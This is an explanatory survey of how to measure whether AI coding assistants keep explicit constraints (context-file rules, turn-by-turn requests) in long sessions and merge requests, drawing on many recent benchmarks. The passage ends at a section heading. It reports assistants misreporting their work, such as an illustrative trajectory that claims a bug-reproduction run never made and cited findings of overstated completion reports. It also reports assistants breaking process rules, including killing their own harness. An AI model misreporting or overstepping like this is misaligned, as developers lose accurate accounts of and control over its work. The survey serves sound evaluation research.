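# Measuring whether AI coding assistants keep to explicit constraints in long sessions and in real merge requests

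## What is measured, and why passing tests does not show it

An AI coding assistant is a language model with tools for reading a code repository, editing files and running commands. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant may run dozens of commands before it answers. Developers usually also care how the assistant does the work. They may tell it to leave a directory alone, add no new packages or run the tests before committing. Each of these instructions is a *constraint*, an explicit rule about how the assistant should do the task or what conditions the result must meet, as distinct from the task itself.

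Developers object to broken constraints more often than to any other problem, at least among objections that leave a record. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 real coding sessions and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the assistant or pushed back. Broken constraints appeared in 38.33% of the episodes, misread intent in 26.95%, and inaccurate reports by the assistant about its own work in 22.58%; one episode can carry several labels. Episodes became rarer over the period of the study, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. These figures don't give the rate at which assistants break constraints, because they leave out breaches that developers never noticed or quietly repaired. Measuring that rate requires writing the constraints down, giving the assistant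 a real chance to keep or break each one, and then inspecting what it did.

### A running example

Suppose a developer wants to add partial refunds to a payments service, so that a shop can return 4 euros of a 10-euro charge. The repository contains a *context file*, which coding assistants read as standing instructions. Usual names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and some assistants accept either, among them Copilot's coding agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). Over 60,000 open-source projects use the first of these formats by the count on its website, AGENTS.md, where the sample file already includes an instruction to run the tests before every commit. (A commit is a saved set of changes.) The payments service's context file has five rules:

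1. **Folder rule:** edit only the refunds folder.
2. **Dependency rule:** add no dependency, meaning no outside package.
3. **Reproduction rule:** reproduce a bug before fixing it.
4. **Test rule:** run the test suite before each commit.
5. **Reporting rule:** list, in the final message, the commands actually run.

The work takes six *turns*. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does before the next one, and the six together make a *session*, one continuous piece of work between a developer and an assistant. The developer's requests are:

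1. Write a function that refunds part of a charge.
2. Make it available through the service's refund interface.
3. Reject refunds that add up to more than the original charge.
4. Support currencies with different numbers of decimal places. For this the assistant may add one named package for decimal arithmetic, and no other; this replaces the dependency rule.
5. Fix a bug: three refunds of a third each leave one cent of the charge behind.
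6. Open a merge request.

A *merge request* (GitHub calls it a pull request) is a set of changes that someone proposes for review before it joins the main code. The refunds folder has its own list of packages, so the assistant can add the decimal package without leaving the folder. The rule changes in turn four, and by the AGENTS.md convention an explicit message from the user overrides the context file. An evaluator who kept applying the old wording after that turn would count a permitted package as a breach.

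Six turns is a plausible session length, a little above the middle of the three medians Tang and colleagues found: three user messages per session in Cursor, five in Claude Code and eight in OpenCode. A session with few messages may still be long, because a single turn can involve a lot of work.

A coding assistant combines a model with a *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, which some papers call scaffolds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A score for "Claude Opus" therefore means little unless the harness is also named. The evaluator works from the *trajectory*, the full record of the session, including its messages, tool calls, commands, outputs and edits.

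### Two trajectories, one patch

Suppose two assistants do the refund work. Both add the decimal package in turn four, stay inside the folder, and run the whole test suite before every commit. They differ in turn five. In trajectory A, the assistant writes a test for the missing cent, runs it, gets a failure, corrects the rounding and runs the test again. In trajectory B, the assistant corrects the rounding first and then adds the test, so the test passes on its first run. In turn six, B's final message lists a run that reproduced the bug among its commands, but the trajectory contains no such run.

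| Rule | Where the evidence lies | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Paths of the changed files | Kept | Kept |
| Dependency | Package list, and the turn in which it changed | Kept | Kept |
| Reproduction | Order of test runs and edits in turn five | Kept | Broken |
| Test | Commands before each commit | Kept | Kept |
| Reporting | Final message against the commands in the trajectory | Kept | Broken |

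The two sessions produce identical patches that pass every test. Inspecting the patches therefore cannot distinguish the sessions. More tests would not help, since each would give the same result on both patches.

The difference between the trajectories matters even though the code is the same. The fix is right in this case, but only the failing run in trajectory A shows that the new test catches the bug. A reviewer who has only trajectory B sees a test that has never failed and a false assurance that it did. If the assistant had misunderstood the bug, it could have produced the same sequence of a change, a new test and a pass.

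Some verdicts in the table can come from a *check*, a script that returns a verdict on one constraint. A check suits the folder rule because a few lines of code can compare the changed paths with the permitted one. It is harder for a script to determine whether a particular run really reproduced the reported bug, so evaluators often give such items to a *judge*, a language model, with or without tools, that returns a verdict on one constraint. Checks and judges can both be wrong. Evaluators can test them on a *fixture*, an artificial test case whose correct verdicts its author knows in advance. Trajectory B could serve as a fixture because its author wrote it to break two particular rules. If a check or judge is run on each of the five constraints and every verdict is "kept", two of those verdicts are wrong.

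A verdict of "kept" also does not show that the rule changed what the assistant did. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. In Trajectory A, the assistant keeps the test rule, but nothing shows that it would have skipped the tests otherwise.

### Two ways to count

The five verdicts can be combined into two different scores. The *constraint rate* is the share of constraint verdicts that are "kept". With one verdict per rule for the whole session, trajectory A scores five out of five and trajectory B three out of five, or 60%. The *all-constraints rate* is the share of turns or tasks in which the assistant kept every constraint. Here each session counts once, as a success or a failure. B is a failure, and further breaches would not change that.

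Across the two sessions, the constraint rate is 80% (eight verdicts out of ten) and the all-constraints rate is 50%. Both figures are correct, but each on its own gives quite a different picture of the assistant. Papers also name the rates inconsistently, calling the constraint rate CSR, atomic compliance or accuracy, and the all-constraints rate ISR, C-ISR or FCCR.

The count also depends on the number of *opportunities*, which are cases where a constraint applies and the assistant could keep or break it. The reproduction rule has one opportunity in the refund session, because only turn five involves a bug. Without turn five, there would be no bug to reproduce, and a verdict of "kept" would be meaningless. Huang and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts (pass, fail and not applicable) and leave the not-applicable ones out of the denominator.

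### Working code, kept constraints, truthful reports

An evaluator of the refund session can separately check whether the code works, whether the assistant kept the constraints, and whether it truthfully reported what it did.

Tests are a reasonable way to measure whether code works, but passing them does not show that the assistant kept to the constraints. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real GitHub issues, counts a solution as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the existing ones, according to Anthropic. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured both task completion and adherence to constraints on the same programming tasks. The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, completed 43.6% of the tasks but satisfied every constraint on only 19.0%.

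The same gap appears outside programming. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right end state through a violation. About 27% of GPT-5's successes on simulated retail and airline tasks were corrupt, as were 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. These figures include failures to answer the customer's question or respect the customer's intent, so they don't measure only broken procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found breaches of the system's protocol in customer-service runs with a perfect outcome score. The most common breach was minor. In 128 of 140 traces from Claude, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade. The final database was still correct, and the outcome score depended on the database and the agent's final communication. That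 particular breach may not matter, but an outcome score doesn't distinguish a harmless breach from a dangerous one if the end state is correct.

Truthful reporting needs to be measured separately, because a developer who was not watching the session knows it mainly through the assistant's final message. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also studied a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the assistant had conceded. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. Outright invention was less common. In one case the assistant merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result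 and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed.

When coding agents misreport their work, they seem to overstate how much they finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their trajectories and found nine reports that the trajectories contradicted. In all nine, the builder claimed to have completed the task. The trajectories contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure.

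*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports results that look milder. It tested fourteen combinations of model and harness in small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut, and most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut in 12 runs. This is compatible with the 37.24% because the assays counted one specific and rather blatant behavior in short prepared tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, in reports of any length.

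To judge an assistant's report, an evaluator needs a record that the assistant did not write as an account of itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records an agent leaves: its plan, its log of executed tool calls, and its report. The agent writes the plan and the report in its own words, so only the log records what ran. This is why the false entry in trajectory B will probably be found only when someone compares the final message with the commands.

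In the refund example, the reporting rule makes one part of truthful reporting a constraint, so keeping constraints and reporting truthfully partly overlap. Without that rule, trajectory B's report of a test run that never happened would break no constraint, but it would still be false. Trajectory A could keep all five rules and still claim that refunds now work in every currency after testing only two. Whether the code works is separate from both, because an assistant can keep every rule, fail to finish the feature, and accurately tell the developer so.

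### How the tests developed

For some years, researchers measured instruction-following and programming ability separately. IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave models single prompts with requirements that a script could verify, such as a minimum number of words, and made scoring each constraint individually a standard practice. SWE-bench, released the same year, moved programming tests into real repositories and scored the outcome by running tests. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a comparison of benchmarks as having 2,294 tasks and no constraints. The two kinds of measurement began to come closer together in 2025 with AgentIF, which had 707 single-turn tasks drawn from agents' work in general, each with about twelve constraints. Early in 2026, *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues) applied constraint scoring to repository work under three coding harnesses,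 with rules from context files, system prompts and other sources. *MTAC-IFBench* then extended this scoring to sessions of about seven turns in which the user adds rules and replaces earlier ones.

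## Turning written instructions into checkable constraints

The five rules in the refund example each fit on one line and require one thing. Real context files are longer and messier, so an evaluator has to turn their text into a list of constraints before measuring anything. That means splitting the text, deciding which pieces are checkable, and writing down when each one applies and what counts as keeping it. Mistakes at this step affect every later figure, because a missed constraint gets no verdict and a misunderstood one may get the wrong verdict.

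### What projects write

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census of 22,854 popular, recently active public GitHub repositories. Each had at least 1,000 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks) and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Language models then split the files into 341,852 statements and labeled each one.

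The median repository's instructions are 818 words long. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Rules about the code appear in 88.7% of repositories with instruction files, rules about workflow in 85.4%, and rules about the assistant's own behavior in 79.3%. The most common specific subject is verifying the work before declaring it done (49.7%). An evaluation of only the final code would therefore miss much of what the instructions require.

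Most rules are plain imperatives. Prohibitions appear in 77.8% of repositories but make up only 15.8% of an average repository's *directives*, Zarzycki's term for statements with binding force. Vague directives are rare, at 3.5%. A more common difficulty is that 74.0% of directives give no reason, though a reason often settles an unclear case. Projects also contradict one another. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting the AI and 59 repositories require it, so a standard checklist can't replace the project's own file.

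The breakdown by topic is less reliable than these percentages suggest. Zarzycki, the only human reviewer, labeled 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. The models agreed with these labels in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a description or a rule (excluding references), but in only 43–50% on its subject area. They agreed with each other much more closely, so agreement between two models does not validate their labels.

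### Splitting the text

The models in the census split text by meaning and ignored line breaks. They kept an introductory phrase with its list, but split independent rules under one heading into separate statements. Each statement includes the original words, so a reader can trace it back to the file, and a restatement that makes sense on its own. Zarzycki accepted the boundaries of 55 of the 60 reviewed statements.

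The instruction "run the tests and the linter before committing, and keep commit messages short" contains three constraints. An evaluator who scores it as one has to give an assistant that skipped only the linter either full marks or none.

A rule can also be split too far. Dividing "reproduce a bug before fixing it" into "reproduce the bug" and "fix the bug" loses the order, which is the point of the rule. An assistant could fix the bug first, undo the fix to demonstrate the failure, and satisfy both constraints. In ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues keep the single constraints and add another item for the relation between them.

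The developer's message in turn four of the refund session also needs splitting, because it permits one named package and forbids all others. The assistant can't break a permission, so the permission gets no separate verdict, but it exempts the named package from the prohibition.

### Explicit, actionable and observable

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, use three criteria to decide which instructions can become checks:

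- **Explicit:** the file states the instruction directly and clearly, so nobody has to infer it from an example or the context.
- **Actionable:** it describes a concrete development behavior that an agent can reasonably perform while changing software.
- **Observable:** someone can verify compliance from the files and other artifacts the agent produced or changed, without guessing at its intentions or reasoning.

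Indentation in a code sample fails the first criterion if no sentence tells the assistant to copy it. "Care about our users" is explicit but not actionable. "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable but fails the third criterion, because the final code doesn't show whether the assistant did it. A linter is a program that scans code for likely errors and breaches of style. If the code is already clean, the files look the same whether or not the assistant ran the linter. A style error in the final code doesn't prove that the assistant skipped the linter, since it may have run it and ignored the warning.

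Instructions about commands are the most likely to be unobservable. In the corpus of Voria and colleagues, instructions for building and running the project made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions, but only 2.9% of those that were also observable. Overall, 44% of the candidate instructions met all three criteria.

Voria and colleagues worked from commits, so they couldn't see whether a linter had been run. An evaluator with a trajectory could find the run by searching the commands. Whether a rule is observable therefore depends on the evidence as well as the rule, and an evaluator should state which evidence the label "observable" assumes. All five refund rules are explicit and actionable, but an evaluator who had only the final files could check just the folder rule and most of the dependency rule.

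Observability is also the criterion that a language model is most likely to mislabel. One of the researchers checked a model's labels for 2,113 instructions and found that 95.5% were correct for explicitness, 97.3% for actionability and 85.0% for observability. Over 90% of the corrections to observability labels, and to the resulting decisions about whether to include an instruction, changed a yes to a no. If reviewers have limited time, it is best to check the instructions that the model marked as observable.

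A rule can pass all three criteria and still refer to something that no longer exists. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Treude and Baltes that found outdated references to code in the context files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. Before accepting a constraint, the evaluator should look up every path, command and function name in the version of the repository the assistant will receive.

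### What to record

For each instruction, Voria and colleagues record the original text, a category, the decision on each criterion and a description of compliant behavior. Zhu and colleagues give each item a yes-or-no question, a pass condition, a judging method and the type of evidence to inspect (code changes, trajectory or commit messages).

A session of several turns needs more than this, because a rule can start late, lapse or give way to another. The record should also contain the constraint's *scope* (the files, commands or messages it covers), its *trigger* (the event that makes it applicable), its *lifetime*, its *priority* in a conflict, and whatever *replaces* it. The refund rules would look like this:

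| Rule | Scope | Trigger | Lifetime | Priority and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | All files in the repository | Any edit | Turns 1–6 | Yields to an explicit user message; none arrives |
| Dependency, first version | All outside packages | Adding a package | Turns 1–3 | The user's message in turn 4 replaces it |
| Dependency, second version | All outside packages except the named one | Adding a package | Turns 4–6 | Outranks the context file |
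| Reproduction | Bug fixes | A bug to fix | Turns 1–6; triggered in turn 5 | Yields to an explicit user message; none arrives |
| Test | The whole test suite | Each commit | Turns 1–6 | Yields to an explicit user message; none arrives |
| Reporting | Commands run in the session | The final message | Turns 1–6; triggered in turn 6 | Yields to an explicit user message; none arrives |

The dependency rule has two rows because the message in turn four makes it two constraints.

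Recording the trigger guards against a *vacuous pass*, in which a rule counts as kept though it never applied, as the reproduction rule would in a session without a bug. Huang and colleagues leave such cases out of the count, but Zhu and colleagues tell their judge to pass a conditional constraint if its condition never arose. An evaluator who has recorded the trigger can use either method later. Such conditions are common in real files. In Zarzycki's census, 54.7% of repositories with instructions tie at least one rule to a moment in the workflow, and 53.7% state an exception.

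An instruction's lifetime also matters between sessions, since projects had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creating them. Voria and colleagues save each distinct version of a context file and link it to the commits made while that version was in force, so that no commit is judged against a rule written after it.

The list of constraints sometimes differs from the request that the assistant receives, especially when a language model has polished the request. In those cases, Zhu and colleagues base the checklist on the request. If the request softens a constraint, they soften the checklist item to match, and if it omits the constraint, they drop the item.

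### Why the assistant should see the original wording

Restating a rule helps whoever has to check it, but giving the restatement to the assistant is riskier because wording can change whether the assistant complies. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* with one artificial rule, which required a short marker comment directly below the first line of every Python function the assistant added or modified. They worded it as a plain instruction, as an instruction with a reason, as a conditional ("if you add or modify a Python function...") and as a prohibition on adding or modifying a function without the comment.

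The researchers appended one version of the rule at a time to the existing context files of 86 programming tasks from ten repositories. They ran every version three times on each task with four combinations of harness and model. The rule always came last in the file, so its position and the text around it stayed the same. A session counted as compliant only if every function the assistant added or changed carried the comment.

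| Harness and model | Plain | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording had a statistically significant effect on compliance in the first three combinations, and in all three the assistant followed the conditional less often than the plain instruction or the one with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an assistant overlooks a conditional more easily because it first has to judge whether its action meets the condition. Adding a reason had no consistent effect, with compliance falling for Sonnet 5 and rising for gpt-oss-120b.

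The study used only one sentence per style, so some of the differences may come from the wording of that sentence rather than the style. The prohibition was a double negative that forbade leaving something out, so its poor results in particular may not carry over to a simple ban such as "do not edit this folder".

Evaluators can restate a rule for the check or judge, but they should show the assistant the project's own wording. Rewriting "run the tests before each commit" as "if you commit, run the tests first" would make it easier for a script to check, but a similar change lowered Opus 5's compliance by about 14 points. Wording also affects comparisons between models. Opus 5 leads Sonnet 5 by 6 points when the rule is a plain instruction and by 53 when it is a prohibition, so a ranking based on one phrasing is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

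### Reading a rule too narrowly or too broadly

An evaluator can misread a rule even with the original wording at hand. Voria and colleagues had a language model write a script for each instruction, and one of the researchers compared 94 of the accepted scripts with their instructions. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. When a context file gave a particular filename or type name to illustrate a convention, the script required that exact name, so it reports a breach whenever the assistant follows the convention with a different name.

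Zhu and colleagues instruct their judge to treat building code as a necessary step and not to penalize it, because in languages such as Java and Rust an assistant has to build the code before it can test it. Without this instruction, if a developer asked the assistant to run only the refund tests, the judge could read the rule too broadly, as a ban on every other command, and count the build as a breach.

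The best time to settle borderline cases is before the first run, when nobody knows which assistant the decision will favor. For example, the decimal package in turn four might install a second package that it needs. If "no other" rules out that second package, the assistant can't use the decimal package the developer allowed. The record should state that packages the decimal package requires are allowed, and that any other package the assistant adds is a breach.

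### ANCHOR

An evaluator can look for constraints in a context file. Zhu and colleagues instead collected developers' instructions to coding agents, their review comments and their feedback on finished work, and labeled the constraints they found. Senior engineers merged near-duplicates and decided borderline cases, leaving 78 types in 10 categories. The table gives the number of constraints in each category, an example, and the average share that assistants kept across seven models, each in two harnesses.

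| Category | Constraints | Example | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 371 | Search with rg, not grep | 55.7% |
| Workflow | 512 | Reproduce the bug before trying to fix it | 50.1% |
| Scope of changes | 518 | Change no more than three files | 66.6% |
| Code style | 223 | Use snake_case for Python variables | 65.7% |
| Implementation | 283 | Catch specific exceptions | 63.9% |
| Environment | 70 | Stay compatible with Python 3.10 | 63.2% |
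| Dependencies and build | 49 | Add no third-party package | 72.4% |
| Security and dangerous operations | 49 | Do not use sudo | 68.7% |
| Testing | 530 | Add a regression test for the bug | 56.6% |
| Output and reporting | 231 | Support conclusions with command output | 41.0% |

The four categories with the lowest compliance are reporting, workflow, tool use and testing, where the evidence is largely in the trajectory. An evaluator who has only the final files will therefore tend to see the constraints that assistants keep most often, and may overestimate compliance. The dependency and security categories have only 49 constraints each, too few to rank them reliably. Category scores also depend on how the designers defined the categories, and MTAC-IFBench uses its own taxonomy.

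ANCHOR has 358 tasks from 23 repositories, each based on a real GitHub issue with a known solution. For every task, a language model chose relevant constraint types and wrote constraints that named actual files, commands or functions. It was told to discard any constraint that a senior engineer would not plausibly set, that would block the task, or that nobody could judge clearly. The model saw the reference solution while doing this and was told not to copy it into the constraints, but some of it may still have leaked in.

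This produced 2,836 single constraints, about eight per task, and 600 further items for relations between them. There are three relations:

- **AND** passes if the assistant keeps all the linked constraints.
- **THEN** passes if the assistant keeps both constraints in the stated order. The reproduction rule has this form.
- **PRIORITY** links two constraints that conflict on purpose. It passes if the assistant keeps the more important one, whatever happens to the other.

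Assistants had the most trouble with order, satisfying 46.7% of THEN relations on average, compared with 58.1% for AND and 64.0% for PRIORITY. Some of the shortfall may be judging error, since the judge agreed less well with human reviewers on difficult cases of order and priority.

Five senior engineers independently audited the individual constraints in 50 of the tasks. They rated 94% as feasible, 94% as consistent with the repository and 96% as realistic. Those are good figures for generated text, but if the infeasible 6% were scattered at random, with eight constraints per task, about 40% of tasks would contain at least one constraint that no assistant could keep. Defects probably cluster, which would make the true share lower. The audit can't settle this because the engineers rated each constraint separately, not as part of a set.

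Zhu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, kept 70.1% of single constraints and satisfied 63.7% of the relations. It passed every item in 19.0% of tasks, compared with 12.3% for the next best, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures don't show the limit of current performance. The harness made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, passed 58.5% of all items in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline.

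### Whether an assistant could keep every constraint

A low all-constraints rate is a fair criticism of an assistant only if the assistant could have kept all the constraints at once. Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks without the constraints. Across the seven models in two harnesses, adding the constraints raised task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with individual changes between −4.1 and +4.5. This comparison alone does not show that the constraints are compatible with the tasks or with one another.

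That doesn't follow, as Zhu and colleagues themselves point out, because an assistant can complete a task while ignoring a constraint. Suppose the refund request also required an entry in a changelog outside the refunds folder. The folder rule forbids that edit, so the assistant must either break the rule or leave out the entry. The refund tests pass in both cases. Even if every task in a benchmark contained such a contradiction, the completion rate might not change.

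ANCHOR deliberately includes some conflicting constraints. When an assistant correctly breaks the less important constraint in a PRIORITY relation, the relation passes, but the constraint still counts as broken in the all-constraints rate. If the conflict is real, a perfect score on that task is impossible.

A single trajectory that completes the task and keeps every constraint directly shows that the constraints are satisfiable. An engineer can produce one by hand before giving the task to any assistant. In the refund example, trajectory A is such a trajectory, so contradictory instructions cannot explain trajectory B's two breaches.

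## Building long test sessions, and what they have found

ANCHOR gives an assistant one request with all its constraints and judges the result. That approach doesn't suit the refund session, where one rule changes in turn four and another first applies in turn five, after the assistant has spent four turns reading files, running commands and writing code. An evaluator needs a session at least that long to test whether a rule still has any effect so late.

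Designers of a long test session decide who sends the later messages, whose code each turn starts from, what the assistant is told after a mistake, and when it is given the rules. These decisions can greatly change a score. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM-5, run in the OpenCode harness, lasted 4.5 turns on average without test feedback and 57 when it could read its test failures and try again.

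Several benchmarks with long sessions, including StaminaBench, score only whether the code works. They are useful guides to session design, but they don't measure how often assistants keep to constraints.

### Scripted turns or a simulated user

With scripted turns, every assistant gets the same messages in the same order. The evaluator knows beforehand which constraints apply in each turn and can write the checklist once. But a script can't answer an assistant's questions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) sent each assistant a single message, with nobody available to answer questions. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a clarifying question instead of code in 38 of 150 sessions. McMillan reported those sessions separately because they contained no code to check, so the model's compliance rate covers only the sessions in which it wrote code.

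The alternative is a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gives the simulated user the full requirements of each. This user opens with a short, vague request, looks at what the assistant has done, and brings up further requirements over several turns. It can search and read the assistant's workspace but can't edit code or run tests. It imitates the manner of the most common type of user in a collection of real coding sessions, a developer who writes short messages and cares about exact interface details.

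Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 21.3% to 18.8%. The benchmarks' original tests and grading criteria scored the final code in both conditions, so these figures measure whether the code worked. An audit of 287 failed trajectories is more relevant to constraints. A language model labeled the reasons for each failure, and about a third of its labels were for forgotten requirements, which the user had raised in an earlier turn and the assistant never implemented.

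The simulated user also affects the result. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a plainer simulated user with no persona, which gave the requirements when asked. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, in about 3.6 exchanges per session, compared with 22.7% in 6.9 exchanges with the persona. When they kept the persona but had GPT 5.5 play it instead of Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% in 11.8 exchanges. About 12% of the failure labels were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned.

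That last problem is serious for anyone measuring constraints, because an assistant can't break a rule it never received. An evaluator who uses a simulated user should count each constraint as starting when it appears in the trajectory, not when the session plan called for it. A reasonable compromise is to script the wording and timing of every constraint and limit the simulated user to answering questions.

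### Whose code the next turn starts from

In a persistent session, each turn starts from the workspace as the assistant left it. The evaluator can instead reset the workspace to a reference solution before each turn, which shows how the assistant handles that turn when all the earlier work is sound.

In *EVOCODE-BENCH*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a persistent condition with a reset condition. Their benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 turns each, 227 turns in total. Every task includes at least one correction and one requirement that conflicts with an earlier one. In the persistent condition, the tests after each turn cover every requirement still in force. A failure ends the session, and all later turns score zero. Each assistant gets four attempts at a task and earns credit for a turn if any attempt reaches it and passes. In the reset condition, the assistant gets one attempt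 at each turn, starting from the reference solution.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reset score of the 13 models, 78.9%, but its persistent score of 44.0% ranked third, behind Opus 4.7 (76.7% reset, 54.0% persistent) and GPT-5.5 (74.4% reset, 52.4% persistent). The later requests don't seem to be harder in themselves, since the average reset score stayed between 52% and 57% from turn three to turn eight, while the persistent score kept falling.

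Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to problems that build up in the assistant's own workspace, but some of it comes from stopping at the first failure. An assistant with a 90% chance of passing each turn, regardless of earlier turns, would pass ten turns in a row in only 35% of attempts, although its reset score would be 90%. The four attempts offset part of this, but some gap would remain even if the accumulated code caused no problems.

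The next message arrives only after the assistant's code passes the tests, so the workspace in the persistent condition never starts a turn with a failing test. The assistant inherits code that passes but may be awkward to change or contain faults that the tests missed. It also has a long record of its own earlier work, which an assistant starting from the reference solution doesn't have, so the two conditions differ in the conversation as well as the code.

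For constraints, the choice between persistent code and a reset affects how often one mistake counts. Suppose an assistant puts its currency code in a shared folder in turn four, which breaks the folder rule. If the rounding bug in turn five is in that code, the obvious fix breaks the rule again. A reset after turn four would prevent the second breach. The persistent version is closer to what a developer would experience, while the reset version is better for finding which turns are difficult. EvoCode-Bench tests only how the code behaves, so neither of its scores covers rules about how the assistant works.

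### What the assistant learns after a mistake

StaminaBench shows how much difference feedback can make. The assistant first writes a web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 change requests, each combining five changes such as a new field or a renamed type of record. A program generates the tests, and the session ends at the first turn the assistant can't get right. Sobal and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with several harnesses, running 20 sessions for each combination.

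Without feedback, GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness did best, lasting 6.2 turns on average. With two retries and detailed error messages, GLM-5 in OpenCode lasted 57.0 turns. With two retries but only a notice that some test had failed, it lasted 10.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from the detail in the error messages.

An evaluator of constraints could give similar feedback, for example by telling the assistant that it edited a file outside the refunds folder. This is a fair test, because developers often give such feedback, but it measures whether the assistant can repair a breach after someone points it out. To measure whether the assistant follows the rules unaided, the evaluator has to withhold the verdicts until the session is over.

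Ending the session at the first breach works badly for testing constraints because assistants rarely keep all of them in a turn. In MTAC-IFBench, the best model on average kept every constraint in 27.6% of the first two turns, so most sessions would stop almost immediately. Wen and colleagues send the next scripted message whatever the assistant has done.

StaminaBench accidentally exposed violations of one process rule. Its instructions tell the assistant to stop a process only by its ID number. Some assistants stopped every process matching a loose pattern, including their own harness. This ended 11 of the 20 sessions with the model Nemotron Super in the OpenHands harness. An assistant that used a narrower pattern would have broken the same rule without affecting its score.

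Sessions of 100 turns are also expensive. The 20 sessions with GLM-5 in OpenCode used 4.5 billion input tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes). Sobal and colleagues estimate the same sessions would cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Rules given once, repeated or replaced

If the user gives a rule once and never mentions it again, the session tests whether the assistant still follows it later. Repeating the rule in every message is an easier test, because the assistant only has to follow a fresh reminder. Replacing the rule with a new one tests whether the assistant can switch. An evaluator can use all three in one session but should score them separately.

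When a user gives a rule only once, the message should state how long it applies. "Don't add packages for this" in turn two could apply to that turn or to the whole session, and an assistant that reads it differently from the test designer hasn't forgotten the rule. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by stating in each message that its constraints apply to all later turns.

Rules in context files are harder to classify, because the harness controls when they reach the model. In McMillan's setup, Claude Code loaded the main CLAUDE.md when the session started and read similar files in subfolders when it worked in those folders. It didn't read AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan added a line to CLAUDE.md that imported it in order to test whether the assistant followed it.

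*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests a much longer set of standing instructions, though in office work rather than programming. Each task takes place in a simulated company and has its own policy document of 20 to 124 pages, or roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The assistant has to apply details from the document dozens of tool calls after reading it. The benchmark checks the spreadsheets the assistant wrote, the tickets it filed, and the emails it sent or correctly withheld. These checks measure whether the assistant followed constraints, but they suit rules about results better than rules about the order of steps.

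In a long session, the assistant may also lose access to the rules. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Suppose this happens after turn four of the refund session, and the summary includes the assistant adding the decimal package but not the user allowing it. If the assistant then rereads the context file, it finds the old rule against all dependencies and might follow it by removing a package that the code needs.

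Compaction can also end a session early. In StaminaBench, Nemotron Super and Qwen3-Coder-Next tended to call tools while OpenCode was compacting the conversation, which OpenCode treats as an error. This ended 8 of 20 sessions for Nemotron Super and 5 of 20 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. An evaluator should log every compaction, save the summary, and note which constraints it still contains, in order to tell whether the model ignored a rule or the harness had deleted it.

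### How Wen and colleagues built MTAC-IFBench

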